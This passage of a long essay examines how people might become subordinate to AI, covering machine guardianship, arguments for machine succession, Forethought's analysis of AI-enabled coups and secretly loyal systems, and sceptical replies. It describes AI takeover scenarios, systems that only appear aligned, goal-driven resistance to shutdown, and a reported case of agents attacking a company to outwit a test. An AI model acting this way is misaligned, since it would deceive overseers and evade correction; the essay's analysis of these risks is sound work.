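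Virtue is a separate problem. A machine might have no greed or vanity, but it would also need to care about the right things, and about everyone's interests rather than its owners'. That would require solving the alignment problem. Even if engineers solved it, Dahl's complaint that no group has demonstrated its fitness to rule would still apply, because the machine would have to demonstrate its fitness to people who, unlike Raz's captain, couldn't judge the demonstration.

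Even a guardian that met all of Dahl's requirements would face an objection from the philosopher David Estlund, who calls it the "expert/boss fallacy" to infer a right to rule from superior knowledge. A doctor may know far better than her patient which operation he needs, but she still needs his agreement to perform it. Rost applies the point to COMPAS, the risk-scoring program in the *Loomis* case. Researchers found that it predicted no better than untrained volunteers with very little information. But even outperforming judges would not give a program the right to decide who goes to prison, and the court in effect accepted this when it let the scores inform a sentence without determining it.

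Other writers explain what a ruler needs besides expertise. Thomas Christiano, a political philosopher, holds that institutions must treat people as equals in a way that those people can recognize. A superintelligence might weigh everyone's interests equally and still fail this test, because nobody could tell that it was doing so. Evan Fox-Decent's theory of the state as a trustee is more favorable to machine rule, because a trustee may act without being chosen as long as it serves the people in its charge and the arrangement can be revoked. But if people can revoke the arrangement, the machine is not a guardian in the full sense, and they are not subordinate to it.

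A defender of guardianship can reply that if machine government would prevent a famine that elected governments would mishandle, people who insist on ruling themselves are asking others to die for it. Those deaths would still count against Estlund's principle, but the principle shifts the burden of argument. The defender now has to show that the benefits are large enough to override a right, and that people couldn't get most of them by keeping the machine as an adviser. They probably could while they were still able to judge its advice. Once they couldn't, a parliament that approved every recommendation would in practice be letting the machine rule.

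### Machines as humanity's heirs

Advocates of succession go further and want machines to replace humanity. If no people are left to be ruled, there is no subordination in the long run. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, described such a future in his book *Mind Children* (1988). He compared the machines of his day to newborns that still needed parental care. He expected them to become as complex as people within a century and eventually to surpass everything people know. The human race would be "usurped by its own artificial progeny", but he denied that this meant oblivion.

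In *After Life* (1989), Moravec explained why he expected the change to be so fast. He judged that machines had risen from the mental level of bacteria to that of insects during the twentieth century. Once machines matched human minds, he thought, culture could escape its "limiting Darwinian roots", because each generation of minds would design a smarter one without waiting for biological evolution.

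Moravec says little about why people should welcome the future he describes. Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) gives a moral argument. Shiller assumes that engineers will be able to build minds that match natural ones in every morally relevant way, including consciousness and the capacity for happiness, and that they will be able to leave out human defects without much difficulty. Evolution favoured traits that helped people's ancestors survive, whether or not those traits made them happy, so people age, fall ill, want things they can't have and treat each other cruelly.

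Shiller adds the principle that people should greatly improve the well-being of future generations if they can do so with comparatively little sacrifice, even if this changes who those future beings are. He starts his defense from most people's belief that it is wrong to gain a small benefit now by doing great harm to people in the future. Heavy pollution, for example, is wrong even though it also changes who meets whom and which children are born, so many of its victims would not have existed without it.

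In such cases the polluters have not made any particular person's life worse than it would have been. Shiller infers that the rule against harming the future must really forbid choosing a lower overall level of well-being when a higher one is available. He argues that people then have much the same reason to choose a higher level when they could settle for a lower one. Since land, energy and materials are limited, and well-designed artificial beings could use them to live better lives than humans, he concludes that it would be good to let humanity die out and leave the resources to them.

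Shiller rules out force and suicide. He suggests that each human generation could be smaller than the last, with artificial descendants to keep the final one company. He leaves open whether people have a strict duty to do this or whether it would just be a good thing to do. He answers the objection that struggle and imperfection give human life its depth by saying that designers could include as much imperfection as is good for their creations, and that nobody thinks people are lucky to get cancer. He expects it to be easier to build a good life from scratch than to improve the human body through medicine. He also argues that diversity could survive, because artificial beings could differ from one another more than people do, and "a token number" of humans could live on in small communities.

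Richard Sutton, who won computing's Turing Award and helped found reinforcement learning (training by reward), argues that succession is inevitable. He gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel four reasons in September 2025: no government or consensus represents humanity as a whole, researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. The successors might be AI systems or technologically augmented humans.

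Sutton thinks people should be proud of creating machine successors. In his account, dust gave rise to stars, stars to planets, and planets to life. Living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, and now they are giving rise to things that are designed. In a February talk, *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) called AI the "inevitable next big step in the development of the universe" and urged people to embrace it with courage. He told Patel that people can choose to see the machines as offspring and celebrate their achievements, or to see them as alien and feel horror.

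Similar ideas circulate socially among people who build AI. Laura Spinney (2026), in *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?*, reports a European researcher's account of a Silicon Valley dinner where the guests all worked in AI. The host told them that theirs was the last generation that would need to think about having children biologically. The remark is paraphrased secondhand, and the host expected people to upload their own minds, a more comforting prospect than Shiller's.

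### Doubts about replacing people

The good that Shiller predicts depends on the successors being conscious. He admits that he can't properly defend this assumption in his article, but he sketches an argument for it. If artificial neurons did everything that natural ones do, the resulting creature would behave like a person, and people already infer from behaviour that other animals have feelings. He calls it "very reasonable" to hold that nobody could ever know whether a machine was conscious, but warns that critics who rely on this view don't answer the moral question, since they would have to reconsider if the science improved.

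That is fair as far as it goes, but the doubt is more damaging for a plan of replacement than for most plans. Suppose that a given stock of resources supports human lives of total value h or artificial lives of total value m, and that artificial lives without consciousness are worth nothing. If p is the probability that the machines are conscious, replacement has the higher expected value only when

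p × m > h

If artificial lives were ten times as valuable as human ones, the probability that the machines are conscious would have to exceed one in ten. Anyone who expects artificial lives to be enormously more valuable can therefore recommend replacing humanity on very weak evidence of machine consciousness. This calculation leaves out the possibility of waiting. Humanity could wait for better evidence and still step aside later, but if it died out first and its successors turned out to feel nothing, the mistake could not be reversed. Sutton's reasons for taking pride in machine successors don't address this risk, because they concern intelligence and design and would apply equally to machines that felt nothing.

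Consent creates a different problem. Shiller says that nobody should force the change on living people, and that anyone may have children. If so, some people will surely have them, and humanity won't die out. Their descendants, like the people in Shiller's token communities, would share a planet with far more capable beings that held most of its resources. Unless they had some way of limiting those beings' power, both groups would be subordinate to machines through a choice that others had made.

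Sutton also says that change should be voluntary. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that succession is inevitable, since people can't freely accept something they have no power to refuse. He replied to Patel's worries by saying that most people have never had much influence over governments or atom bombs. That may be true, but people with little influence can try to get more, and succession would end their attempts. Rost reports that some prominent researchers consider it wrong even to develop superintelligence without humanity's explicit consent. By that standard, replacing humanity would require at least the same consent.

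Shiller treats the wish for human beings to continue as a bias, comparable to prejudice in favour of one's own race or sex. The comparison isn't quite right, because people can value a particular thing and its history without claiming that nothing could be better. Parents who care most about their own children needn't believe that other children matter less, and somebody who wants her language to survive needn't think it is better than others. If people value humanity in this way, a better replacement would not make up for everything that was lost, though it doesn't follow that humanity must continue no matter what.

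Continuity might not require human bodies, however. Danaher argues in *Why we should create artificial offspring* that doing so could make people's present lives more meaningful. One of his reasons concerns what he calls the collective afterlife, the human-like lives that go on after a person dies. If people want someone to carry on what they started, machines might do that. Much would then depend on the machines' values. Patel made this point to Sutton by saying that the Nazis were human too, yet people would be alarmed to hear that the next generation would be Nazis. He suggested raising AI as one raises children, with integrity and sound values but no fixed plan for their lives. Sutton asked whether there are any values that everyone could agree on, and Patel said he didn't think so.

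### Whether people want AI to govern

Public opinion can't decide whether guardianship or succession is right, but it bears on whether either would begin with people's agreement. Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 5,023 American adults from 9 to 15 June 2025, mostly online, with a margin of error of 1.6 percentage points for the full sample. One question began "How much of a role do you think artificial intelligence (AI) should play", and then named areas of life one at a time. According to Pew Research Center's questionnaire, respondents could choose a big role, a small role, no role at all or "not sure", and each randomly assigned half of the sample saw a different set of five areas. About 2,500 people therefore answered for each area. Some of the results, in per cent, were:

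| Area | Big role | Small role | No role | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting the weather | 35 | 39 | 12 | 14 |
| Searching for fraud in government benefits claims | 32 | 38 | 15 | 14 |
| Identifying suspects in a crime | 23 | 38 | 22 | 17 |
| Selecting who should serve on a jury | 5 | 28 | 47 | 19 |
| Making decisions about how to govern the country | 4 | 23 | 60 | 13 |
| Advising people about their faith in God | 3 | 8 | 73 | 16 |

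Seventy per cent of Americans would let the state use AI to look for benefit fraud, but support falls steeply when the task is to govern. This looks like Estlund's distinction between an expert and a boss. However, Pew didn't ask respondents for their reasons, and many may have thought that AI would govern badly.

Pew did ask about reasons in another part of the survey, in an open question to 1,515 people who had rated AI's risks to society as high or very high. Nine per cent gave AI taking over as their main reason, while 22 per cent said that AI makes people too dependent, lazy or less inclined to think. Among all respondents, 61 per cent wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives, up from 55 per cent in August 2024.

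These figures come from one country, and the question about governing is vague. A "small role" could mean anything from summarising documents for a minister to drafting the budget. Respondents also had no reason to imagine a superintelligence with a long record of success, so the 60 per cent who chose "no role" may have been rejecting the AI they knew in 2025. Another question allows for better AI in the future, though it concerns personal decisions rather than government. Pew asked whether AI will ever reach a point where the respondent would "trust it to make important decisions for you". Only 13 per cent said yes, the same share as in August 2024, but the share who said no fell from 63 to 54 per cent and the share who were not sure rose from 23 to 33 per cent.

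## The case that the masters would be the people who own the machines

Pew did not ask whose orders an AI would follow if it helped to govern. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), Norbert Wiener considered this question more pressing than whether machines would rule on their own. He was answering Père Dubarle, a Dominican friar who had reviewed his earlier book *Cybernetics* in Le Monde in December 1948.

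Dubarle imagined a *machine à gouverner*, or governing machine, that would gather figures on production and markets, combine them with the average psychology of the population and calculate what would probably happen next. Drawing on game theory, the mathematics of contests between players who each plan around the others, he reasoned that a state with such a machine would be the best-informed player at every level and could offer everyone else a choice between "immediate ruin, or planned co-operation". He didn't expect it soon, because people keep changing the rules of politics as they play. He thought the predictions would be stable only if a skilled player exploited the ignorance of the masses, or if people had enough goodwill to leave their decisions to a few players with arbitrary privileges. Either condition amounts to domination in Pettit's sense.

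Wiener thought the machine itself was too crude to be frightening. The real danger, he wrote, was that a person or a bloc of people would use such machines, "though helpless by themselves", to increase their control over everyone else. Leaders might also govern without machines, using techniques as indifferent to human possibility as if a machine had devised them. He thought both sides in the Cold War were already doing something like this. In 1947 he had seen only "a very slight hope" that the benefits of cybernetics would outweigh its contribution to the concentration of power.

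Part of Wiener's argument is weaker now than it was in 1950. He believed that machines could not dominate people so long as they could not cope with the variety of human behaviour, and they now cope with far more of it. But his worry about the people in charge doesn't depend on that weakness, because a more capable machine is more useful to whoever commands it.

### Why rulers need people who can refuse

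Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar develop a modern version of this worry in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, an institute that studies AI strategy. They start from the fact that even a dictator needs soldiers to carry weapons, officials to implement policies and a large workforce to keep the economy running. Any of these people can refuse an order, warn somebody or go on strike.

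More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but military coups are rare in mature democracies. Forethought attributes this to soldiers who are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. In episode 46 of AXRP, a podcast on AI risk, Davidson explained in August 2025 why that expectation matters, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Singh argues that soldiers mostly want to avoid killing one another and so want to be on the winning side. A plotter therefore has to convince them that the coup has already succeeded. He might capture the radio station and announce that the generals support him, or call the generals together, tell them that they have all agreed, and wait to see whether anyone objects.

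In Davidson's example of how a minority can win, a plotter with a tenth of the army storms the main buildings and silences the key commanders. The rest of the army may prefer the old government, but few will risk saying so if they don't know that the others prefer it too.

In an executive coup, an elected leader removes the checks on his power until none are left. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, which was a healthy democracy for decades in the twentieth century but was widely considered authoritarian by 2020. Such a leader also needs many helpers and has to give them a cause they can believe in, which limits how openly he can grab power.

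Refusal still matters after a coup. Davidson mentions one in Ghana where the army took power, then returned it to a more democratic government because so many parts of society were unhappy with military rule.

### How automation removes the refusals

Forethought considers AI systems far beyond those of 2025, which surpass the best human experts at planning, persuasion, weapons design and hacking, and can control robots able to replace soldiers. It uses "loyal" to mean only that a system puts one person's wishes ahead of the law and everyone else's wishes.

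The loyalty could be open, since heads of state already have legitimate authority over their armed forces and could insist that military robots obey them. In one of the report's scenarios, an army buys robots in a hurry during a crisis and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. Davidson read the American constitution line by line and could not be confident that it forbids a robot army that does whatever the president says, although he thought such an army was clearly contrary to its intention. Nobody expects a drone today to check whether an order is legal, and people could treat machines with no human operator the same way.

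The loyalty could also be hidden, so that a system appeared to serve the state while really serving somebody else. Forethought considers executives of AI companies the most likely culprits, and fears that one generation of compromised systems could pass the loyalty on to the next until it reached the armed forces. People who might have refused to cooperate would not know about the hidden loyalty. So far the evidence for this is thin. Researchers have trained systems to deceive their users, but Forethought describes the deception as basic and easy to discover. Hidden loyalty also faces two obstacles that a president acting openly would not. Davidson told AXRP that a company would have to fear exposure years later, when someone tried a better test on a stored copy, and that a real army would run on hundreds of different systems, which are much harder to subvert together than one.

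Exclusive access to the most capable systems would also let a plotter do without the strategists, lawyers and engineers whose skills would otherwise be needed and who might reveal the plot. Opponents would lack equally good advice. Forethought expects access to narrow as costs rise, as AI speeds up AI research for whoever is ahead, and as governments centralise development for security reasons. Within a company, restrictions on dangerous abilities might apply to everyone except the chief executive. Some of this narrowing could come from sensible caution. In 2026 Anthropic judged its model Claude Mythos too dangerous for general release and gave it to selected organisations to strengthen their defences. That was probably prudent, but it meant that a private company decided who could use the model for defence.

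### How many people a seizure of power would need

Some invented numbers show how much difference this could make. Take an army of 50,000 soldiers in 100 battalions of 500. A plotter needs ten battalions to act and the other ninety to stay in their barracks. Each battalion has a commander and five company commanders, so 60 officers must knowingly join. If each has a probability p of neither refusing nor giving a warning, and they decide independently, the chance that all n of them go along is

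P = pⁿ

If p is 0.95, the plot has about a 5 per cent chance of getting past its own officers, and thousands of ordinary soldiers would still have to obey.

Now suppose that robots replace those ten battalions and obey one person, who needs the help of two engineers. The chance that both engineers go along is about 90 per cent, and the battalions have no ordinary soldiers left to refuse. Automating this tenth of the army is enough because the plotter never needed the other 45,000 soldiers, who are still human, to do anything.

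| Who controls the ten battalions | People who must go along | Chance that all do |
|---|---|---|
| Human officers | 60 | 5% |
| One person, with two engineers | 2 | 90% |
| Ten officers, each needing a second officer's approval | 20 | 36% |

The last row shows one of the safeguards Forethought recommends, which is to ensure that nobody can command enough machines for a coup without the cooperation of others. With these numbers, it gives some protection, but much less than the human army did.

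The assumption that officers decide independently is wrong. According to Singh, they join because they think others are joining, so a human plot that seems to be winning can gather support much faster than the formula implies. Human refusal has therefore never been as reliable a safeguard as the 5 per cent figure suggests. Automation may make more difference after the plotters have taken power. The Ghanaian officers had to give way because the country could not function without the people who were unhappy with them. Forethought argues that a ruler with enough capable machines could replace strikers, and later his own supporters.

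### Whether a human master would be worse than a machine

Davidson told AXRP that the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States was 10 per cent, a number he called "very made up", and gave about the same figure for takeover by AI itself. He reached the coup estimate by supposing that a couple of the necessary steps had roughly a 40 per cent chance each, which multiplies to 16 per cent, then wondered whether the total should be higher because a company or a president could carry out a coup. The estimate is too rough to establish much beyond his view that the two risks are similar in size. He ranked coups second to AI takeover in importance, but thought additional work on coups would do more good because so few people were doing any.

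In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, a rough note published to get feedback, Davidson (2025) argued that a human ruler could be worse than an AI one. He wrote that people fall far short of their own moral standards, and that current AI models are more patient, honest and selfless than most people. He conceded that future training might focus more on getting work done and less on good conduct, which could make AI systems less nice. In any case, a chatbot's good conduct when it has no power is weak evidence of how an AI system would behave with total power.

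One reader replied on the LessWrong page for *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* that several people there had already considered the question and concluded that human takeover was probably better in expectation. A statistical argument in the piece helps explain how this could be true even if AI systems have better values on average. A takeover is a sign that whoever carried it out has unusually bad values, and the values of future AI systems are much more uncertain than people's.

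To see the effect, score values on a scale where people average 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and AI systems average 60 with a standard deviation of 30. If both follow a normal curve and only the worst 5 per cent ever seize power, the average score of those who do is

E = mean − 2.06 × standard deviation

which gives about 29 for people and about −2 for AI. The better group on average becomes much the worse one once it has taken over. The result depends entirely on the spreads, and nobody has measured them. Nor would a human usurper be a random draw from the population, since the few people in a position to try have already spent years competing for power.

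Some readers of the coup report reasoned that if a human takeover would destroy a tenth of the future's value and an AI takeover all of it, a human takeover would be good news whenever it prevented an AI takeover that had more than a one-in-ten chance of happening. This assumes that the plot doesn't make an AI takeover more likely. But a plotter has to give AI systems control of force while keeping away the people who might have supervised them. Forethought notes that if the systems only appeared to obey, such a coup might succeed for a while, until the systems took power themselves.

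People living under such rule might find it hard to tell whether their masters were the machines or the machines' owners. A human master would eventually die, but his death might not free them. Forethought thinks a coup leader could use AI systems to preserve and pursue his goals far into the future. The people's descendants would then live under the same rule, an outcome known as lock-in.

### Machines that obey and machines that refuse

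Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, pointed out that a president would need the same technology for a loyal robot army that alignment researchers hope to develop. Davidson answered that a president might go ahead with machines that only seemed aligned, so halting alignment research would not protect anyone from the attempt.

Forethought therefore wants military AI systems to refuse some orders, even when a commander insists they are legal. This conflicts with Rost's test of corrigibility, which requires that people be able to correct the machines. For example, the president might order an update to the robots' software. If the robots accept every update, the president can delete the rule against coups before attempting one, but if they refuse the update because it might be preparation for a coup, nobody can repair a real mistake in their judgment.

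Telling the machines to follow the law helps, but somebody has to say what the law means when a constitution is in dispute. Forethought considers several ways to settle this and finds a problem with each:

- If the system follows what the authors of its rules intended, the authors gain enormous power, since they may have had intentions that nobody else could see in the text.
- If it defers to a committee or a court, the members can stage a coup themselves. Today an army would probably ignore a supreme court that claimed the powers of the legislature.
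- If it interprets the text for itself, someone may find a loophole that nobody had thought of.

A better version of the second option would have the system predict what the committee would decide if its members were acting in good faith, but Forethought admits this is hard to define. Its firmest advice is to test the systems on as many strange and controversial cases as possible before anyone relies on them.

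Strict obedience to the law also has a drawback. Filan reminded Davidson that the United States began with an illegal rebellion. If California declared independence illegally but with wide public support, programmers would have determined an automated army's response years earlier, perhaps without realizing it. Davidson conceded that even a careful version of law-following could lock too much in place.

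It would help to separate refusing an order from resisting correction. A robot that stops and waits when it doubts an order does not join the coup, and people can still switch it off. Forethought also recommends that autonomous weapons have remote off-switches that do not depend on the AI's own judgment. But a robot that stops and waits does not protect people as well as soldiers can. Davidson told AXRP that a plotter would need the loyalty of only about 10 per cent of the machines if the other 90 per cent did nothing in a crisis. To defeat him, other people would need the authority to stop the loyal machines, and he would have to be unable to take that authority from them.

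### Dividing the power

Most of Forethought's safeguards try to secure that. Forethought wants AI companies to include rules against helping with coups in their contracts with governments and in the documents that describe how their systems should behave. Outside auditors would check the systems' internals and training data for hidden loyalties. Each company's security would have to hold even against its own senior executives. Armies would buy AI from several independent suppliers, and no single person would command enough of it to seize power. More speculatively, the report suggests forbidding fully autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens, which would leave human troops to deal with any rebellion by citizens.

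Forethought admits that a determined leader could dismantle much of this. It hopes that some leaders would seize power only if it were easy, and that even the powerful will support the rules while they don't know who will end up in control. It also points out that a government cannot rewrite a supplier's contract by itself. These are reasons to act early in a democracy, but they offer much less to people in countries where the ruler has already removed most of the checks. Davidson said he sometimes felt hopeless about those cases.

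A critic might say that the market will keep power from concentrating. Several companies compete, others publish open models that anyone can download and run, and nobody gains much of an advantage if everyone has roughly the same AI. Forethought accepts much of this argument. It wants strategic advice from AI to be widely available and opposes merging development into one national project unless that is necessary to reduce other risks, though it acknowledges that a single project could reduce racing and make theft harder. Davidson thinks that even two independent companies would provide much of the benefit, because each could examine the other's systems, and one company's AI could have the power to shut down a robot controlled by the other company's AI.

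Competition is a good safeguard against one company with a long lead, but a poor one against AI that is openly loyal to a head of state. Citizens with excellent AI at home could not install it on the army's robots, and it would have no legal authority inside a ministry. Competition between countries could make matters worse by pushing them to automate their armies before the armies are ready. Open models are also limited by hardware. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, a paper that proposes a tax on the use of AI, point out that a handful of rich countries hold most of the advanced chips needed to train and run the leading models. And Forethought would not share weapons research widely, since terrorists could use it.

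### States that no longer need their citizens

A government could also keep holding elections while gradually losing its reasons to listen to its people. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares a state that gets most of its income from AI with a rentier state, which gets most of its income from a natural resource instead of from taxes on its people. A government that controls oil wells, for example, needs few workers or taxpayers. In the first version of the essay, Drago quotes Laine's summary of the mechanism, in which AI that replaces labour reduces society's incentives to care about people and makes those who already hold power more effective and harder to remove. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) treats a related outcome, in which AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions, as a tail risk, meaning it is unlikely but very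 serious.

Irwin and colleagues use a formula from the economists Korinek and Lockwood to show how far a government's income from workers could fall. The largest share of national income that taxes on labour can raise is

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

where α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital and ε is an elasticity that governs the taxable labour base. If ε is 0.5 and capital takes 40 per cent of income, the maximum is about 46 per cent. If capital takes 90 per cent, it is less than 10 per cent. The government would then have to find its money elsewhere, and the companies that own the AI would be the obvious place to look.

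How this would affect citizens is less certain. Irwin and colleagues write that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman "live in abject poverty", but they give no poverty figures for any of the three. The description fits Venezuela's recent crisis much better than it fits Saudi Arabia and Oman, which the World Bank classes as high-income countries. There can be a great deal of hardship in a country with a high average income, but the claim about most citizens looks wrong for these two.

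The comparison with oil states may be more relevant to subordination without poverty. Saudi Arabia's rulers can afford to keep their citizens reasonably comfortable without giving them the means to replace the king, which is a closer match for the river towns than mass poverty would be. Oil doesn't always have this effect. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, and Venezuela combined oil with elections for decades before its democracy failed. The institutions people build before the money arrives seem to matter a good deal.

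An oilfield stays valuable with little further effort, whereas a company with a leading AI model has to keep spending to stay ahead of its rivals. Competition might therefore prevent any one company from living on easy profits. But the government would still not need workers, because it could tax whichever company was winning.

Irwin and colleagues propose a "token tax", a percentage surcharge on each use of an AI model. Companies measure and charge for that use in tokens, which are small pieces of text. The tax revenue would go to the country where the customer is, even if the computers are abroad. Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass the tax soon, while governments still have reasons to care about their citizens.

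But revenue from AI itself creates the rentier problem. Forethought warns that a head of state who can raise enormous sums by taxing AI projects may lose the economic incentive to keep citizens prosperous. The token tax partly avoids this because it falls on final consumers and not on sales between businesses, so the treasury would still depend on people having money to spend. But if most of that money came from the state, citizens would be paying the tax out of their state allowances, and they would depend on the state much more than it depended on them. This could happen without a coup, as a form of the gradual disempowerment that Sienicki and Sienicki describe.

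## The case that the fear is misplaced

Sparrow's scenario of a friendly ruler and Forethought's scenario of a robot army could happen only if AI could do most of what a government or an army does and people let it. Sceptics doubt that such AI is coming or that people would lose control of it. Some think the discussion mainly serves the companies that build AI.

### Machines without a will

Wiener had used Arthur Samuel's checkers program as his example of a machine that escapes its maker's control, and Samuel replied in the journal Science on 16 September 1960. "A machine is not a genie," he wrote, in a passage that Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel* reprints. He argued that machines have no will and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, everything that comes out of them was put in by someone. Any intentions a machine seems to have, he said, are its programmer's,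 or "subsidiary intentions" derived from them by rules the programmer set. He thought anyone who disagreed had to believe either that magic exists or that the human will is an illusion.

Samuel held this view for decades. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Samuel (1981) returned to the dispute in comments on an earlier, calmer paper by Wiener, who in the early 1950s still thought that machines endangered people only as an embodiment of "our own stupidities and shortcomings". According to Samuel, Wiener was calm because he believed that computers would always be far simpler than brains and therefore severely limited. Samuel disagreed about the limits and expected computers to take over many tasks that Wiener had ruled out, but he still agreed with Wiener's calm conclusion. He called Wiener's later fears almost paranoid and accused people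 who shared them of "flaying the computer for man's failings".

Samuel was right that a machine can do damage without hatred or ambition, and that people remain responsible for what they build. His argument is weakest on the subsidiary intentions that a machine derives from its instructions. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the standard argument that almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to keep running and to protect the goal from change. A system told to keep the reservoirs full has a reason to avoid being shut down, even if nobody gave it a wish to survive, because it can't fill them once it is off. So Samuel could be right that machines only carry out human intentions, and people could still be unable to stop one.

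Samuel's picture of programming is also outdated. Developers of current AI models choose a training method that adjusts billions of numbers, and nobody writes the rules the finished model follows. OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026 mainly to learn how a test scored them and to outwit it, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. That aim is a subsidiary intention in Samuel's sense, but no programmer specified the rule that led to it.

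The complaint about "man's failings" reappears in what Swoboda and colleagues call the Argument from Human Frailty. According to this argument, AI could cause a catastrophe only in combination with human weaknesses, such as carelessness, greed or bad regulation. Societies have good reasons to reduce those weaknesses anyway, so they needn't devote many resources to superintelligence scenarios. Swoboda and colleagues answer that people may have to study those scenarios to find out which weaknesses matter. They also imagine researchers who work separately and sensibly, but whose results become dangerous when someone combines them. A defender can call this a failure of coordination, and so a human weakness too, but then any harm from any technology would count as one, and the argument would no longer be specific to AI.

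The argument about subordination is strongest where the masters are people. The council that controls the river towns' water is a plain case of human failing. But the remedy works only if somebody can correct the people who fail, and the towns have lost the power to correct the council.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a more developed sceptical case in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean that people can understand and govern AI with familiar institutions, and that its effects will take decades to unfold. A normal technology can still be important, and they count electricity and the internet as examples.

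Narayanan and Kapoor begin by distinguishing between inventing a method, building products with it, and getting organisations to change how they work. Progress in the laboratory can be very fast while the later stages stay slow. Factory owners needed about forty years to get the full benefit of electric motors, because they had to redesign their buildings and reorganise work. In medicine and other fields where mistakes are dangerous, caution slows adoption further, often for good reason. They cite a widely used program for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals.

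Narayanan and Kapoor also separate capability from power. A system that can plan a city's water supply has authority over the pumps only if people grant it. They therefore put less weight on giving AI the right goals than on ordinary controls around it, such as audits, monitoring, limits on access and devices that cut a system off when it misbehaves. They expect supervising AI to make up a growing share of human work.

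Other sceptics make the related argument that people could intervene before AI caused human extinction. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct this as the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. Steven Pinker's answer to the danger of a doomsday computer is "don't build one". Blake Richards and others argue that even a superintelligence would need people to supply its chips and electricity until somebody had automated the whole economy, and that people could reconsider at every stage. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, asked whether people wouldn't notice the danger and turn the computers off, though he has since warned of existential risk from misuse.

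Swoboda and colleagues accept that there are real checkpoints before anyone builds a superintelligence. They give little weight to later ones, because a system that can out-plan and out-persuade everyone could earn money on the markets and win over public opinion. (One co-author, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a pause in AI development.) This reply depends heavily on how superintelligence is defined. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that intelligence can grow without limit along a single scale, so the two sides are partly discussing different kinds of machine.

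The checkpoints look less reassuring when the danger is subordination. Richards and his co-authors argue that a superintelligence would preserve humanity because people would be as essential to it as oxygen-producing plants are to people. Plants survive under that arrangement but have no say in it. Schmidt also passes over Minsky's point that people may notice the danger and still be unable to accept the consequences of a shutdown. Slow adoption does not mean that people can reverse it either, as with the factories that took forty years to convert to electricity and did not go back to steam.

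Narayanan and Kapoor have since narrowed the disagreement. Late in 2025 they published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with Daniel Kokotajlo and other forecasters who expect superintelligence soon. Both sides agreed that a strong form of general AI would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon, that alignment remains unsolved, and that critical systems should stay out of AI's control. Their remaining disagreement is mostly about how soon such AI could arrive and how quickly it would spread.

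### The harms already here

Some critics object less to the prediction than to its effect on the public. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that people offered a choice between AI apocalypse and AI redemption are being asked to ignore data centres and AI weapons while technology executives grow extremely rich. Swoboda and colleagues attribute the same complaint to a 2023 *Nature* editorial, the philosopher David Thorstad and the AI researcher Timnit Gebru, who questioned the motives of people who invest heavily in AI and then warn of its dangers.

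Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument as four claims about talk of existential risk: it attracts investment, gives executives who want to regulate themselves a dominant voice, lets companies turn the conversation towards the future, and draws lawmakers' attention to hypothetical systems. They find little evidence for any of these claims. The success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment. Tobacco and energy executives also dominated policy debates, but by playing risks down. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, the opposite of what we would expect if the argument were right.

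These replies are slightly dated, because Swoboda and colleagues rely partly on President Biden's executive order on AI, which covered bias and fraud and which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Steady interest in present harms also doesn't show how much more attention those harms would have received if nobody had talked about extinction. Swoboda and colleagues concede some trade-offs. For example, removing bias from training data helps people now but may do nothing to keep a far more capable system under control.

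Even if the complaint is correct, it doesn't show that the danger is small, because a company can profit from a true warning. The complaint is also much weaker when the danger is subordination rather than extinction, because surveillance, automated propaganda and autonomous weapons are both present harms and the tools a small group would need to rule through machines.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, raises a different objection in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. She says that evidence must be able to disprove a scientific claim, and that predictions of doom fail this standard. Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor with a doctorate in microbiology, compares making a lethal virus to building a Lego model without instructions, since one piece out of order can ruin the whole. His point weakens the case for one route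 to extinction, but subordination to machines, such as their control of a water board, doesn't require a virus. Khlaaf's objection is harder to answer, because a forecast about people several generations from now is compatible with almost anything that happens today. Forecasters can at least name signs to check in the meantime, such as whether a hospital can still run for a week without its software.

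### What researchers estimate

AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its methods *FAQ*. In one question in the 2023 survey, it asked them what probability they put on future AI advances causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of ...". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes the question in full.

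AI Impacts published the latest round in September 2026, though the answers date from December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, covers the same question and its results. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About a tenth replied, and 1,580 people remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. The median estimate was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent a year earlier, and the mean was about 18 per cent.

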